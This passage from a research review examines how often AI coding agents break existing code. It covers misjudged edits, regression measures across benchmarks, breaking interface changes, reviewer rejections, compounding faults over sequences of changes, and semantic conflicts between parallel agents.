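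The failures that came closest to passing suggest why the files did not help. In one task, the agent had to make opshin, a compiler, reject certain arguments. It got the relevant rule from the code but connected the check wrongly. In another, the agent built the requested optimisation with a bug in it. Neither agent lacked a fact that an instruction file would normally contain. But most of these files contain conventions and commands, and the shop's agent would not have learned about the invoice program from a style guide either.

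Instructions can still affect whether an agent notices damage. The opshin instruction file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the file in its prompt, compared with 3.67 without it. This saved time without a measurable loss of correctness, but running fewer tests of code far from the edit could also leave a side effect undetected.

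An outdated instruction file can give false reassurance. In a case from *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents followed a documented test command that appeared to succeed but ran no tests. The researchers detected no difference in solved tasks. An agent that relied on such a command after editing the shop's order list would have no evidence that the existing features still worked.

Agents may also trust a written rule more than the code they can see. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* added a coding standard to a project whose code did the opposite. In all 39 runs, the agents followed the standard, even when it required worse code. They made the better choice every time when the standard was correct, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard was bad. Both the rule and the better code were in the context window, so the agents had enough information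 to notice the conflict.

### Poor judgement about code the agent has read

Agents may misjudge what they have read, in which case a wider view would not prevent the harm. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Apache Dubbo, a Java framework that lets programs call each other over a network. In Dubbo, a chain of components called resolvers supplies the values of a method's parameters. A resolver's `accept()` method decides whether it handles a parameter, and its `resolveValue()` method supplies the value.

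The agent had to stop the last resolver in the chain from trying to decode data streams. Dubbo's developers had put the check for streams in `resolveValue()`, so the resolver still accepted the parameter but did not decode it, and the framework then inserted the real stream. The agent put the same check in `accept()`, so the last resolver refused the parameter, and three pass-to-pass tests failed.

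Deng and colleagues describe this as poor architectural reasoning. The agent found the right component and understood that streams needed special treatment, but it put the check in the wrong method of that component. More searching for the right file would not have helped. But the consequences of refusing a parameter depend on how the rest of the chain works, and Deng and colleagues' comparison of the two patches does not establish whether the agent had read that code. If it had not, the case resembles the one in the shop. Otherwise, the edit was a mistake in judgement and not locally reasonable.

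Other studies find the same pattern. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that no agent had solved, even though their reference fixes were simple. In 10 of them, the agents found the right file but changed the wrong layer of the program, usually treating a symptom instead of its cause. Deng and colleagues had a model classify the origins of failures that spread through later tasks. About 57% of the recorded events came from logic errors, meaning faulty code in the right place. One early mistake can produce many events, so the 57% is not the share of mistakes that were logic errors.

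Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked the claims about the task and the code in the written reasoning from 400 runs of four open-weight models. Claims about how the existing code behaved were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for claims about what the task required. In one run, the agent assumed that the code already handled every email field in a numbered series, when it handled only the first two.

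Most false claims did no harm, and 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one. But Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to false claims. They replayed the runs, correcting a claim just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then fixed the defect linked to that claim in 89.0% of cases. Correcting all such claims solved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other defects remained or the correction did not affect the tests.

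This is evidence that knowing the right fact at the right moment prevents a mistake, but not that agents mainly need to read more. An agent can hold a false belief about existing code because it never opened a file or because it misread one. Correcting the belief works in both cases, while opening the file helps only if the agent had not already done so, and the numbers do not separate the two cases. They also cover defects of every kind, and most of these may be in the requested behaviour rather than in distant code.

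Researchers could apply the same method to the Dubbo case by returning to the moment before the agent edited `accept()` and adding the code for the whole resolver chain to its context window. If the agent then moved the check to `resolveValue()`, missing information would be a good explanation for the three broken tests. If it made the same edit again, they could tell it that the last resolver must accept the parameter, to see whether it needed an explanation of what the code implied rather than the code itself.

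## How often a single agent change breaks working code

In studies from 2026, about 1% to 45% of coding agents' changes broke at least one existing test. This range partly reflects differences in the models, the tasks, the agents' access to tests and how researchers count regressions. The figures cover every kind of regression, including plain bugs in the edited lines, so they don't measure how often locally reasonable edits break working code.

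### Four measures of damage

The most direct measure is the share of existing tests that an agent's changes break. Researchers can also measure the share of changes that break at least one test. Without running any tests, they can count the changed files that contain a breaking interface change, such as a renamed function. They can also count how many changes the project's developers reject or later revert.

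These measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each make ten changes to the online shop and edit 30 files in total. A researcher runs the same 200 tests after each change, and reviewers only read the diffs. One of agent A's changes stops the shop from starting, so all 200 tests fail. The reviewers reject that change and three others whose style they dislike. Agent B breaks two tests in each of five changes and renames functions in three files, but the reviewers reject only one of its changes.

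| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests broken | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Changes that break at least one test | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Changed files with a breaking interface change | 0 of 30 (0%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Changes that reviewers reject | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Agent A breaks 20 times as many tests as agent B, but B makes five times as many harmful changes. All of A's broken tests come from one patch, and without it A would score 0%. That patch might do the least harm in practice, because everyone would notice that the shop doesn't start.

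One patch in the TDAD experiment broke 322 tests, but Alonso and colleagues still prefer to measure the share of tests broken because it reflects how severe a regression is. It reflects severity only roughly, since the number of failures also depends on how many tests cover the affected code. The reversed order list makes the shop send out wrong invoices, but it might fail only one test, or none.

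Researchers can also average the share of tests that each patch breaks, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) does. In its pilot, Claude Code attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One patch broke five tests, another broke seven, and the other three broke none, yet the average regression rate was 15.4%. The two tasks with regressions must have had few existing tests, so each failure had a large effect on the average. Five tasks are also far too few to estimate how often Claude Code causes regressions.

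### How often existing tests fail

The measures also conflict in real results. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 real tasks, each requiring changes in two or three related repositories. Of the repositories that needed changes, 221 had tests of existing behaviour. The table shows five of the seven combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Repositories with a broken test | Existing tests broken |
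|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 42.50% | 9.05% | 1.16% |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.8 Max | 37.50% | 7.69% | 6.85% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 35.00% | 9.05% | 7.25% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.67% | 14.93% | 3.60% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.83% | 4.07% | 2.82% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 each broke tests in 20 repositories, but Opus 5 broke about six times as many tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke tests in 33 repositories, but only half as many tests as Opus 5.

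Gemini 3.8 Flash broke tests in the fewest repositories, but it also solved the fewest tasks. In about half of its failures, it identified work it needed to do but never delivered it, usually because it was still investigating or planning. An agent that changes little code has few chances to break anything, so a regression rate is hard to interpret without the share of tasks solved.

Adding features was riskier than fixing bugs. Opus 5 broke tests in 3.7% of repositories when it fixed bugs and 14.2% when it added features, and GPT-5.6-sol showed a similar difference. In one task, an agent had to change part of Symfony, a PHP framework for building websites, to create objects through a new interface. The interface raised its own types of errors, and the agent passed these on unchanged, so existing callers no longer received the Symfony errors they expected.

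Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol in Codex on 89 of the tasks with only one repository visible at a time. It broke tests in 24 of 164 repositories, compared with 17 when it could see all the related repositories. This is consistent with a narrower view leading to more side effects, but a difference of seven repositories could easily be due to chance.

Slightly older models did worse in *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026). Its 199 tasks all concern Scorch, a Python library of about 11,000 lines for computing with large arrays of numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 broke existing tests in 27% of tasks, Opus 4.7 in 16%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 45%. The task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite, so the agents had little chance to notice the tests they had broken. Many tasks also involved code that most of the library's operations share, where one mistake can cause many failures.

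In 19 of the tasks, all the tests that Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote for the new feature passed, while at least one older test failed. These cases look most like the shop's edit, because the change apparently did what the agent intended and broke code elsewhere. But Yan and Kjolstad did not check whether the agent had read the code it broke.

The best available figure for the newest models comes from longer sequences of work. Cuadron and Gupta found that Claude Opus 5.5 broke at least one passing test in 22.9% of sequences of 20 requests, or about 1.3% per request if the risk is constant. Most of the tests that agents broke belonged to their own earlier requests, so the risk to the developers' original code was probably lower.

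A test can fail even when a change does no real damage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Wang and colleagues found such tests in 87 of their 120 tasks and relaxed them. One required an error message to contain "generator must be", although the task specified no wording. The problem mostly affects tests of new behaviour, but an old test can also require a detail that no caller relies on.

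### Breaking interface changes by agents and people

These benchmarks don't show whether people would have done better on the same tasks. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared real pull requests by agents and people in Python projects on GitHub. The initial set had 7,191 by agents and 1,402 by people. Keeping only features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactorings and chores (routine upkeep) left 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by people.

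Their tool examines file patches, each of which is the change that one commit makes to one file. It works in four steps:

1. It discards tests, examples and other files outside the core of the program.
2. It uses the diff to reconstruct the affected code before and after the commit.
3. It parses both versions into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code.
4. It compares the trees and looks for 17 patterns that can break callers, such as removing a function or changing its parameters.

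The tool found potential breaking changes in 805 of 23,333 agent file patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 human ones (7.40%). Counting whole pull requests, it found them in 11.3% of those by agents and 21.18% of those by people. The order was different for some kinds of work:

| Type of task | Agent file patches | Human file patches |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
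| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people at writing new code and riskier at maintaining old code. The performance figures don't fit this division, because the researchers group performance work with writing new code, and the agents' rate for it was more than four times the human rate.

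The human results also depend heavily on large pull requests. The 2,733 flagged human patches came from about 217 pull requests, or roughly 13 each, while the agents' 805 came from about 540, or 1.5 each. The overall human rate of 7.40% is possible only if features supplied at least 85% of the human file patches. The human rates for refactoring and chores are therefore based on much less data, and a few unusual pull requests could have changed them considerably.

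The tool counts changes that could break a caller, whether or not any caller exists. It also ignores intent, so it counts a team's deliberate renaming of a function the same as an agent's mistaken one. Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged patches by hand, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. This is good evidence that the tool detects the patterns it looks for, but not that the changes broke anything.

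The tool also misses changes in behaviour that leave the interface alone. It would not detect a reversal of the order in `list_orders`, because the function keeps its name and parameters. Agents could therefore make fewer breaking interface changes than people and still cause more of the side effects this report covers.

The two groups also did different work. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found that, among merged pull requests from the same collection, those by people tended to touch more files and delete more lines. Deleting lines can remove a function that other code calls. Developers may give agents small, well-defined tasks and redesign interfaces themselves. With refactoring, they may do the opposite and ask agents to rename things throughout a program. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks.

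Claude Code had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.10% of file patches, and OpenAI Codex had the lowest, at 2.62%. The study does not identify the models behind the agents, but the pull requests date from 2025 or earlier. The pull requests also carried confidence scores, which were almost no help in finding risky ones. Nearly all the scores were between 8 and 10. Potential breaking changes appeared in 3.94% of patches with a score of 8 and 3.16% of those with a score of 10.

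### Why developers reject agents' changes

Merge rates are only a rough indication of how often agents break code, because developers reject pull requests for many reasons besides regressions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection, but across all programming languages. Developers merged 71.48% of them overall, and the rate for each agent ranged from 82.59% for OpenAI Codex to 43.04% for GitHub Copilot. They merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

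To find out why some failed, the researchers sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available, and gave each one a main reason:

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it in any meaningful way | 228 |
| It duplicated other work | 142 |
| It failed automatic builds or tests | 99 |
| The implementation was incorrect or incomplete | 34 |
| Other reasons, such as an unwanted feature or a licence problem | 59 |

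Regressions are most likely among the 99 that failed automatic checks, but that group also includes code that did not build. An incorrect implementation may only mean that the requested feature did not work. The 228 pull requests that nobody reviewed and the ones that developers merged could contain any number of regressions. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found similarly varied reasons and sorted 326 unmerged bug fixes into 12 categories.

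A count of reverts would reveal some of the regressions that get past review, but it would miss any that developers repair with a new commit instead, as the shop's team could do by changing the invoice program.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent patches. All but 31 had passed the tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch, and they could not run the projects' automatic checks.

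METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The agents used models released by late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' benchmark scores.

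That gap doesn't measure regressions alone, because maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. METR charts the reasons for each model but does not state the percentages. The maintainers judged that some patches broke other code even though those patches had passed every pass-to-pass test. They could have been wrong in some cases, since they read the code without running it.

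Some regressions may also be counted in another category, because METR's definition of breaking other code covers patches that touch unrelated code and cause breakages. The shop's agent edited only the function it needed to change, so a maintainer who noticed the wrong invoices might have recorded a fault in the solution instead.

A change can also be unacceptable without breaking anything. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose criteria come from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. In one task, the agent had to replace a program's warning messages with calls to a new function. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users saw the same text, but the solution failed a criterion that blocks a merge, because a later change to the function could send the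 first line somewhere different from the rest.

Such benchmarks cover newer models but do not measure regressions separately. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, whether it broke working code, missed part of the task or had an unacceptable design.

### Changes that weaken security

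A patch can pass every functional test and still remove a protection that another part of the program relied on. The shop's agent did this when it deleted the ownership check from `get_order`. That check had stopped customers from opening one another's orders through the phone app. All four measures would probably miss the deletion, because the existing tests still pass, the function keeps its name and parameters, and a reviewer who also thinks the check is a duplicate will approve the change.

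Statistics on vulnerabilities in AI-written code don't measure how often a change breaks working code. Ferdous and colleagues cite a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues for the claim that up to 40% of AI-generated code may contain security vulnerabilities. That study covered new code written with a much older model. If an agent adds a shop page that never checks who owns an order, the page is insecure, but the agent has not weakened a protection that other code relied on.

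To measure security regressions, researchers would need to try the same attack before and after each change. For the shop, a test could log in as one customer and request another customer's order through the phone app. If the server refuses the request before the agent's edit and grants it afterwards, the edit removed a protection. If the request succeeds both times, the weakness was already there.

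## How damage builds up across many changes

An agent that breaks something in one change out of fifty may look reliable on a benchmark of single tasks. But in a real project, each change builds on the code left by earlier ones, so small risks add up.

### The arithmetic of small risks

Suppose each change to the online shop has a 2% chance of causing a regression that nobody notices, whatever happened in earlier changes. The chance that the shop is still undamaged after 50 changes is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. If the shop then adds checks that catch 80% of these regressions, the risk per change falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004:

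```
without the checks    0.98^50  = 0.36
with the checks       0.996^50 = 0.82
```

With the checks, the shop can make about five times as many changes at the same risk. After 250 changes, the chance that the shop is undamaged is back down to 37%.

Two percent is realistic for current models. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents on sequences of 20 requests. If the risk of breaking a passing test was the same for every request, it ranged from about 1.3% per request for Claude Opus 5.5 to 2.8% for Kimi K3.

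The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful, partly because some programs are harder to change safely than others. If half of all shops had a risk of 4% per change and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but 56% of shops would be undamaged after 50 changes instead of 36%. The average number of regressions would be the same, but they would all be in half of the shops. Cuadron and Gupta's results show this kind of clustering, although they concern whole sequences and not just regressions. On the first attempt, 16% of the 280 sequences were completed by all ten agents, and another 16% were completed by none. If successes had been independent, the expected number of sequences in each group would have been less than one.

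Checks also tend to miss the same things each time. A test suite that catches 80% of regressions overall may catch nearly all of them in the checkout and none in the sales report. An agent that mostly works on order files would then have far fewer than 80% of its regressions caught.

Finally, one fault can lead to others. This doesn't affect the 36%, which is the chance of never having a first regression, but it affects how much damage follows. Cuadron and Gupta recorded how often agents succeeded at a request, depending on how many of their earlier requests were still failing:

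| Earlier requests still failing | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

Inherited faults don't explain all of this decline, because an agent that has already failed several times is probably working on a difficult program. To allow for this, Cuadron and Gupta also had agents start the requests that came after a failure from the developers' code. Agents failed these requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often than when they started from their own faulty code. Later work seldom removed the faults, as only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again.

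### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues designed their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, around this kind of comparison. It contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode is a series of three real maintenance tasks in their original order. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code, and the developers' own solutions changed a median of 17 lines in one file.

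An agent attempts the second and third tasks of each episode twice. One run starts from the code the developers had at that point, and the other starts from the code the agent produced in the earlier tasks. Both runs use the same instructions, model, tests and limits, and the agent begins each task in a fresh session. Any consistent difference between the runs must therefore come from the inherited code.

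In the first task of one episode, Claude Code wrote a faulty helper in python_unidiff that dropped the line endings from a diff. The second task was to let another part of the library accept text directly. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting into the new place and failed again.

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

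The gap was larger when Pan and colleagues also required every test from the earlier tasks to pass. The table shows how often agents met this stricter standard:

| Later tasks | Pairs | From the developers' code | From the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
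| As above, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The entire 14-point gap comes from tasks in which the agent's code was already failing. In the last row, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so the data are hard to reconcile with a disadvantage of more than half a point. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is as good a base for further work as the developers' code if it passes the earlier tests. Cuadron and Gupta reached nearly the same conclusion with different models. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents' average success rate was one point lower on their own code than on human code.

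This is evidence against the idea that agents' code gradually becomes unworkable even when it passes its tests. But an episode has only three tasks, and poor structure may take longer to cause trouble. It did in parse_crontab, where the agent's narrow fix passed the tests for two tasks before later code failed. The group that passes all earlier tests could also include programs with faults that no test covers, like the shop's wrong invoices.

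### Unfinished work and broken work

The 14-point gap reflects inherited failures, which need not be regressions. Suppose an agent tries to add gift cards to the shop and fails, but breaks nothing that worked before. The gift card tests will still fail when the agent starts its next task, and SWE-Maintain counts this as an inherited failure.

Many of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain are of this kind. When agents continued from their own code, they solved only 14% to 53% of the first tasks, depending on the system and model. Pan and colleagues classified the inherited failures and found that in 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly, and in 26%, it lacked a name the tests expected or used a different signature. In some of that last group, the agent may only have chosen a different interface from the one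 the developers chose.

The strict standard also counts the same unfinished task repeatedly. An agent that starts with failing gift card tests must finish the gift card feature as well as the new task, although nobody has asked it to. Scoring only the new task avoids this problem, and the 5.6-point loss on that measure shows that inherited failures make later work harder. It doesn't show how many of those failures began as side effects.

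Runs that start from the developers' code give better evidence about regressions, because every earlier test passes at the start. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents solved the new task in about 45.6% of these runs, but solved it with all the earlier tests still passing in only 33.6%. So in roughly 12% of runs, or about a quarter of the apparent successes, the agent solved the new task but broke something that had worked.

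That rate is far higher than Cuadron and Gupta's 1.3% to 2.8% per request. One reason may be that the instructions in SWE-Maintain have a median of 24 words, compared with about 600 per request in their benchmark. The models also differ. The agents also could not see the tests for previous tasks, which in an ordinary project would be in the repository for them to run.

Even these regressions may be close to the code the agent was editing. The broken tests belong to the one or two preceding tasks, and in 61% of later tasks the developers changed a file they had already changed earlier in the episode. An agent could easily have read the code it broke, but checking whether it did would require the run logs.

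### Longer sequences

Two other benchmarks follow agents through longer stretches of a project's history. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. The versions in each pair are an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent implements them. Neither agent may run the tests.

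Each round's score depends on how many tests pass. Suppose the old version of the shop passes 80 tests and the new version passes 100. If the agents' version passes 90, it has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. If it passes only 60, it has lost a quarter of the original 80 and scores −0.25. The final score, called EvoScore, averages the round scores and can give later ones more weight.

An agent that repairs 12 tests and breaks two gets the same score as one that repairs 10 and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks in which no passing test ever started failing. They tested 20 models from eight providers, all released by early 2026. For most models, that share was below 25%, and it exceeded 50% for only two, both Claude Opus models.

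These percentages depend on how many rounds a model uses. Over 20 rounds, a constant risk of 6.7% per round would leave 25% of tasks free of regressions. Stronger models often finish sooner, so they have fewer chances to break something. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is weak evidence of a trend.

SWE-Milestone, by Deng and colleagues, has larger tasks. Its 98 milestones come from seven projects in five programming languages, and each combines related commits. The projects' developers changed an average of 27.4 files per milestone. An agent works on its own code in one long session and receives each milestone after submitting its prerequisites.

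Deng and colleagues use the terms precision and recall differently from researchers who study impact analysis. Here, recall is the share of the required new tests that pass, and precision compares the tests the agent fixed with those it broke:

```
recall    = fixed / required
precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A milestone has an average of 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 18 existing ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 18/36 = 0.5 and a score of 0.67, even though it broke only 0.3% of the existing tests. A milestone counts as resolved only if every test passes. The table shows five of the 15 combinations tested.

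| Agent and model | Score | Precision | Recall | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 18.9% | 28.5% | 5.5% |

As the sequences went on, agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady pace, while their cumulative precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues infer that agents can still write new features but can't stop regressions from piling up. This may overstate the damage, because the list of tests that should keep passing seems to come from the developers' version of the project, where every earlier milestone is complete. If so, one old fault counts against every later milestone, and so does a feature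 the agent never finished.

### Hard tasks or bad inherited code

If an agent fails in round 15 of SWE-CI, the cause could be its own mistake in round 3 or a difficult requirement. Chen and colleagues did not run the same round starting from the developers' code, so their results can't distinguish the two. They suspect that agents handle the easy requirements first and then use trial and error on the rest. If so, regressions could become more frequent in later rounds even if the inherited code had no faults.

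Deng and colleagues did make this comparison. When agents started each milestone from the developers' code, they scored above 80%, compared with at most 38% in the continuous runs. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents can therefore solve the milestones one at a time, so the milestones' difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

But inherited faults may not explain the whole gap either. The researchers used separate runs to find gaps in the task descriptions and added missing details until strong models scored 80% to 90%, so the high scores partly reflect how they built the benchmark. The continuous runs also used a single session that lasted hours and was compacted repeatedly, while SWE-Maintain started a fresh session for each task. An agent that never finished one milestone also had to build the next without it. The difference in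 scores combines all of these effects with any damage to working code.

Newer models still do much worse on sequences than on single steps. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features that developers had extended in two to ten stages. The agents completed 62.7% of the first stages, but only 28.5% of the whole features worked at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 83.6% and 49.3%. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, in which agents extend programs they wrote themselves, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the steps by the strictest measure.

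In FeatureArc, most problems came from work that was wrong from the start. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9% contained a defect from an earlier stage. Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6% of the time if it had failed. In 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error.

By contrast, when a whole feature worked, the agent had broken behaviour that existed before it began in only 3.3% of cases. If an agent broke its own first stage while adding a third, the feature would not have counted as working, so the 3.3% excludes such cases. Together with the regressions in Cuadron and Gupta's sequences, the low figure suggests that agents damage their own recent work more often than the developers' older code. The older code may simply be further from the new edits, and it usually has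 tests that the agent can run.

### Two correct changes that fail together

Changes can also cause damage when several agents work at the same time. Each agent normally has its own copy of the repository, so it cannot see what the others are doing. *Claim Plane* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating parallel agents, points out that separate branches keep agents from overwriting one another's files but do not make their planned changes compatible.

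A textual conflict occurs when two changes edit the same lines in different ways, and the merge tool stops. In a build conflict, the merge succeeds but the combined program no longer builds. In a semantic conflict, the combined program builds and runs but behaves incorrectly. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) measures only textual conflicts, because they are easier to reproduce on a large scale. A low rate of textual conflicts is therefore weak evidence that the combined changes work.

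Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that could easily occur in the online shop. The shop reads prices from a database. Agent A makes this faster by keeping a copy of each price in memory, called a cache. It also edits the function that changes a price so that the old copy is deleted:

```
def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
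    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)
```

Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that changes many prices at once. In B's copy of the program there is no cache, so writing to the database is all the function needs to do:

```
def bulk_update(prices):
    db.update(prices)
```

The two changes edit different lines and merge without a textual conflict. Suppose a mug costs €100 in the combined program:

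1. A customer looks at the mug. `get_price` returns 100 and stores a copy in the cache.
2. The shop holds a sale, and `bulk_update` sets the price in the database to 80.
3. Another customer looks at the mug. `get_price` finds the old copy and returns 100.

If one agent adds a cache for prices while another, on a separate branch, adds code that changes a price, each change can work alone and still fail when the two are merged. Once the cache exists, all code that changes a price must also delete the cached copy, or the program may keep using the old price. Human programmers cause the same kind of error, but a team that runs many agents at once will have more unmerged changes at any time, and so more chances for two of them to conflict.

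The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of changes. Ten unmerged changes form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of a semantic conflict, the chance of at least one would be about 4% for ten changes and 71% for 50. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, so *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses where the changes came from to decide which combinations to test first.

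### How often parallel changes conflict

To estimate how often such conflicts occur, Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of merged Django pull requests that had edited at least one file in common. Agents solved each task separately. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran the same tests on each patch alone and on the combination. They counted a semantic conflict only if a test passed with each patch alone and failed with both, which happened in one of 834 runs.

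An earlier version of their analysis found many more conflicts because the researchers had tested each patch only on its own task, but tested the combination on both. If one patch broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure looked like a conflict between the two patches. Any study that counts new failures after a merge could make this mistake.

Xia and colleagues then built tasks in which a conflict was likely, using 12 helper functions from Django. For each function, a prepared change renamed it, added a required argument or changed its return type, while an agent wrote code that called the old version. The two changes failed when combined in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short message describing the other change, 82% of runs succeeded.

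Neither 1 in 834 nor 97% is a good estimate for ordinary work. Reviewers had already accepted the real pull requests, and the developers may have adapted one change to the other. The researchers also left out pairs with textual conflicts, which were about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The constructed tasks, by contrast, forced the agent to use a function that was about to change. The message also described a finished change completely and correctly, while a real agent could often report only its plans or a half-written patch.

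Agents that work in the same copy of a file can make conflicting edits even though they can see one another's changes. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), several agents wrote to one shared document, and software merged their edits automatically. No merge failed, but a preliminary manual check of 60 of the 600 runs found semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and broken references, in roughly 5% to 10% of those checked.

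### Users who edit the code during a run

The user may also change the program during a session. Tan and colleagues found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with coding agents. If the user changes a file after the agent has read it, the agent's context window contains an outdated version of the file.

Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, adds such edits to existing tasks. A separate model prepares a small change, averaging seven lines, that looks plausible but conflicts with the task. The researchers check that the tests fail even when this change is combined with the developers' correct solution. When the agent reaches the relevant code, the software makes the edit and sends the agent a message saying the user made it. It can repeat this up to three times.

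On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate of nine models was 7.7 percentage points lower with these edits than without them. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. The interruption itself did little harm. In a control test, seven of the models received small edits that supported the task without completing it, and their average success rate changed by 0.1 points, compared with a loss of 7.2 points when the edits conflicted with the task.

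Tan and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved without the edit but failed with it. In 63.3% of those failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The agent could have missed the change, or seen it and left it alone. In a smaller test with four models, an unannounced edit lowered success by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Three of the four did worse when a message announced the edit, which would fit with agents deferring to the user, though the differences were small.

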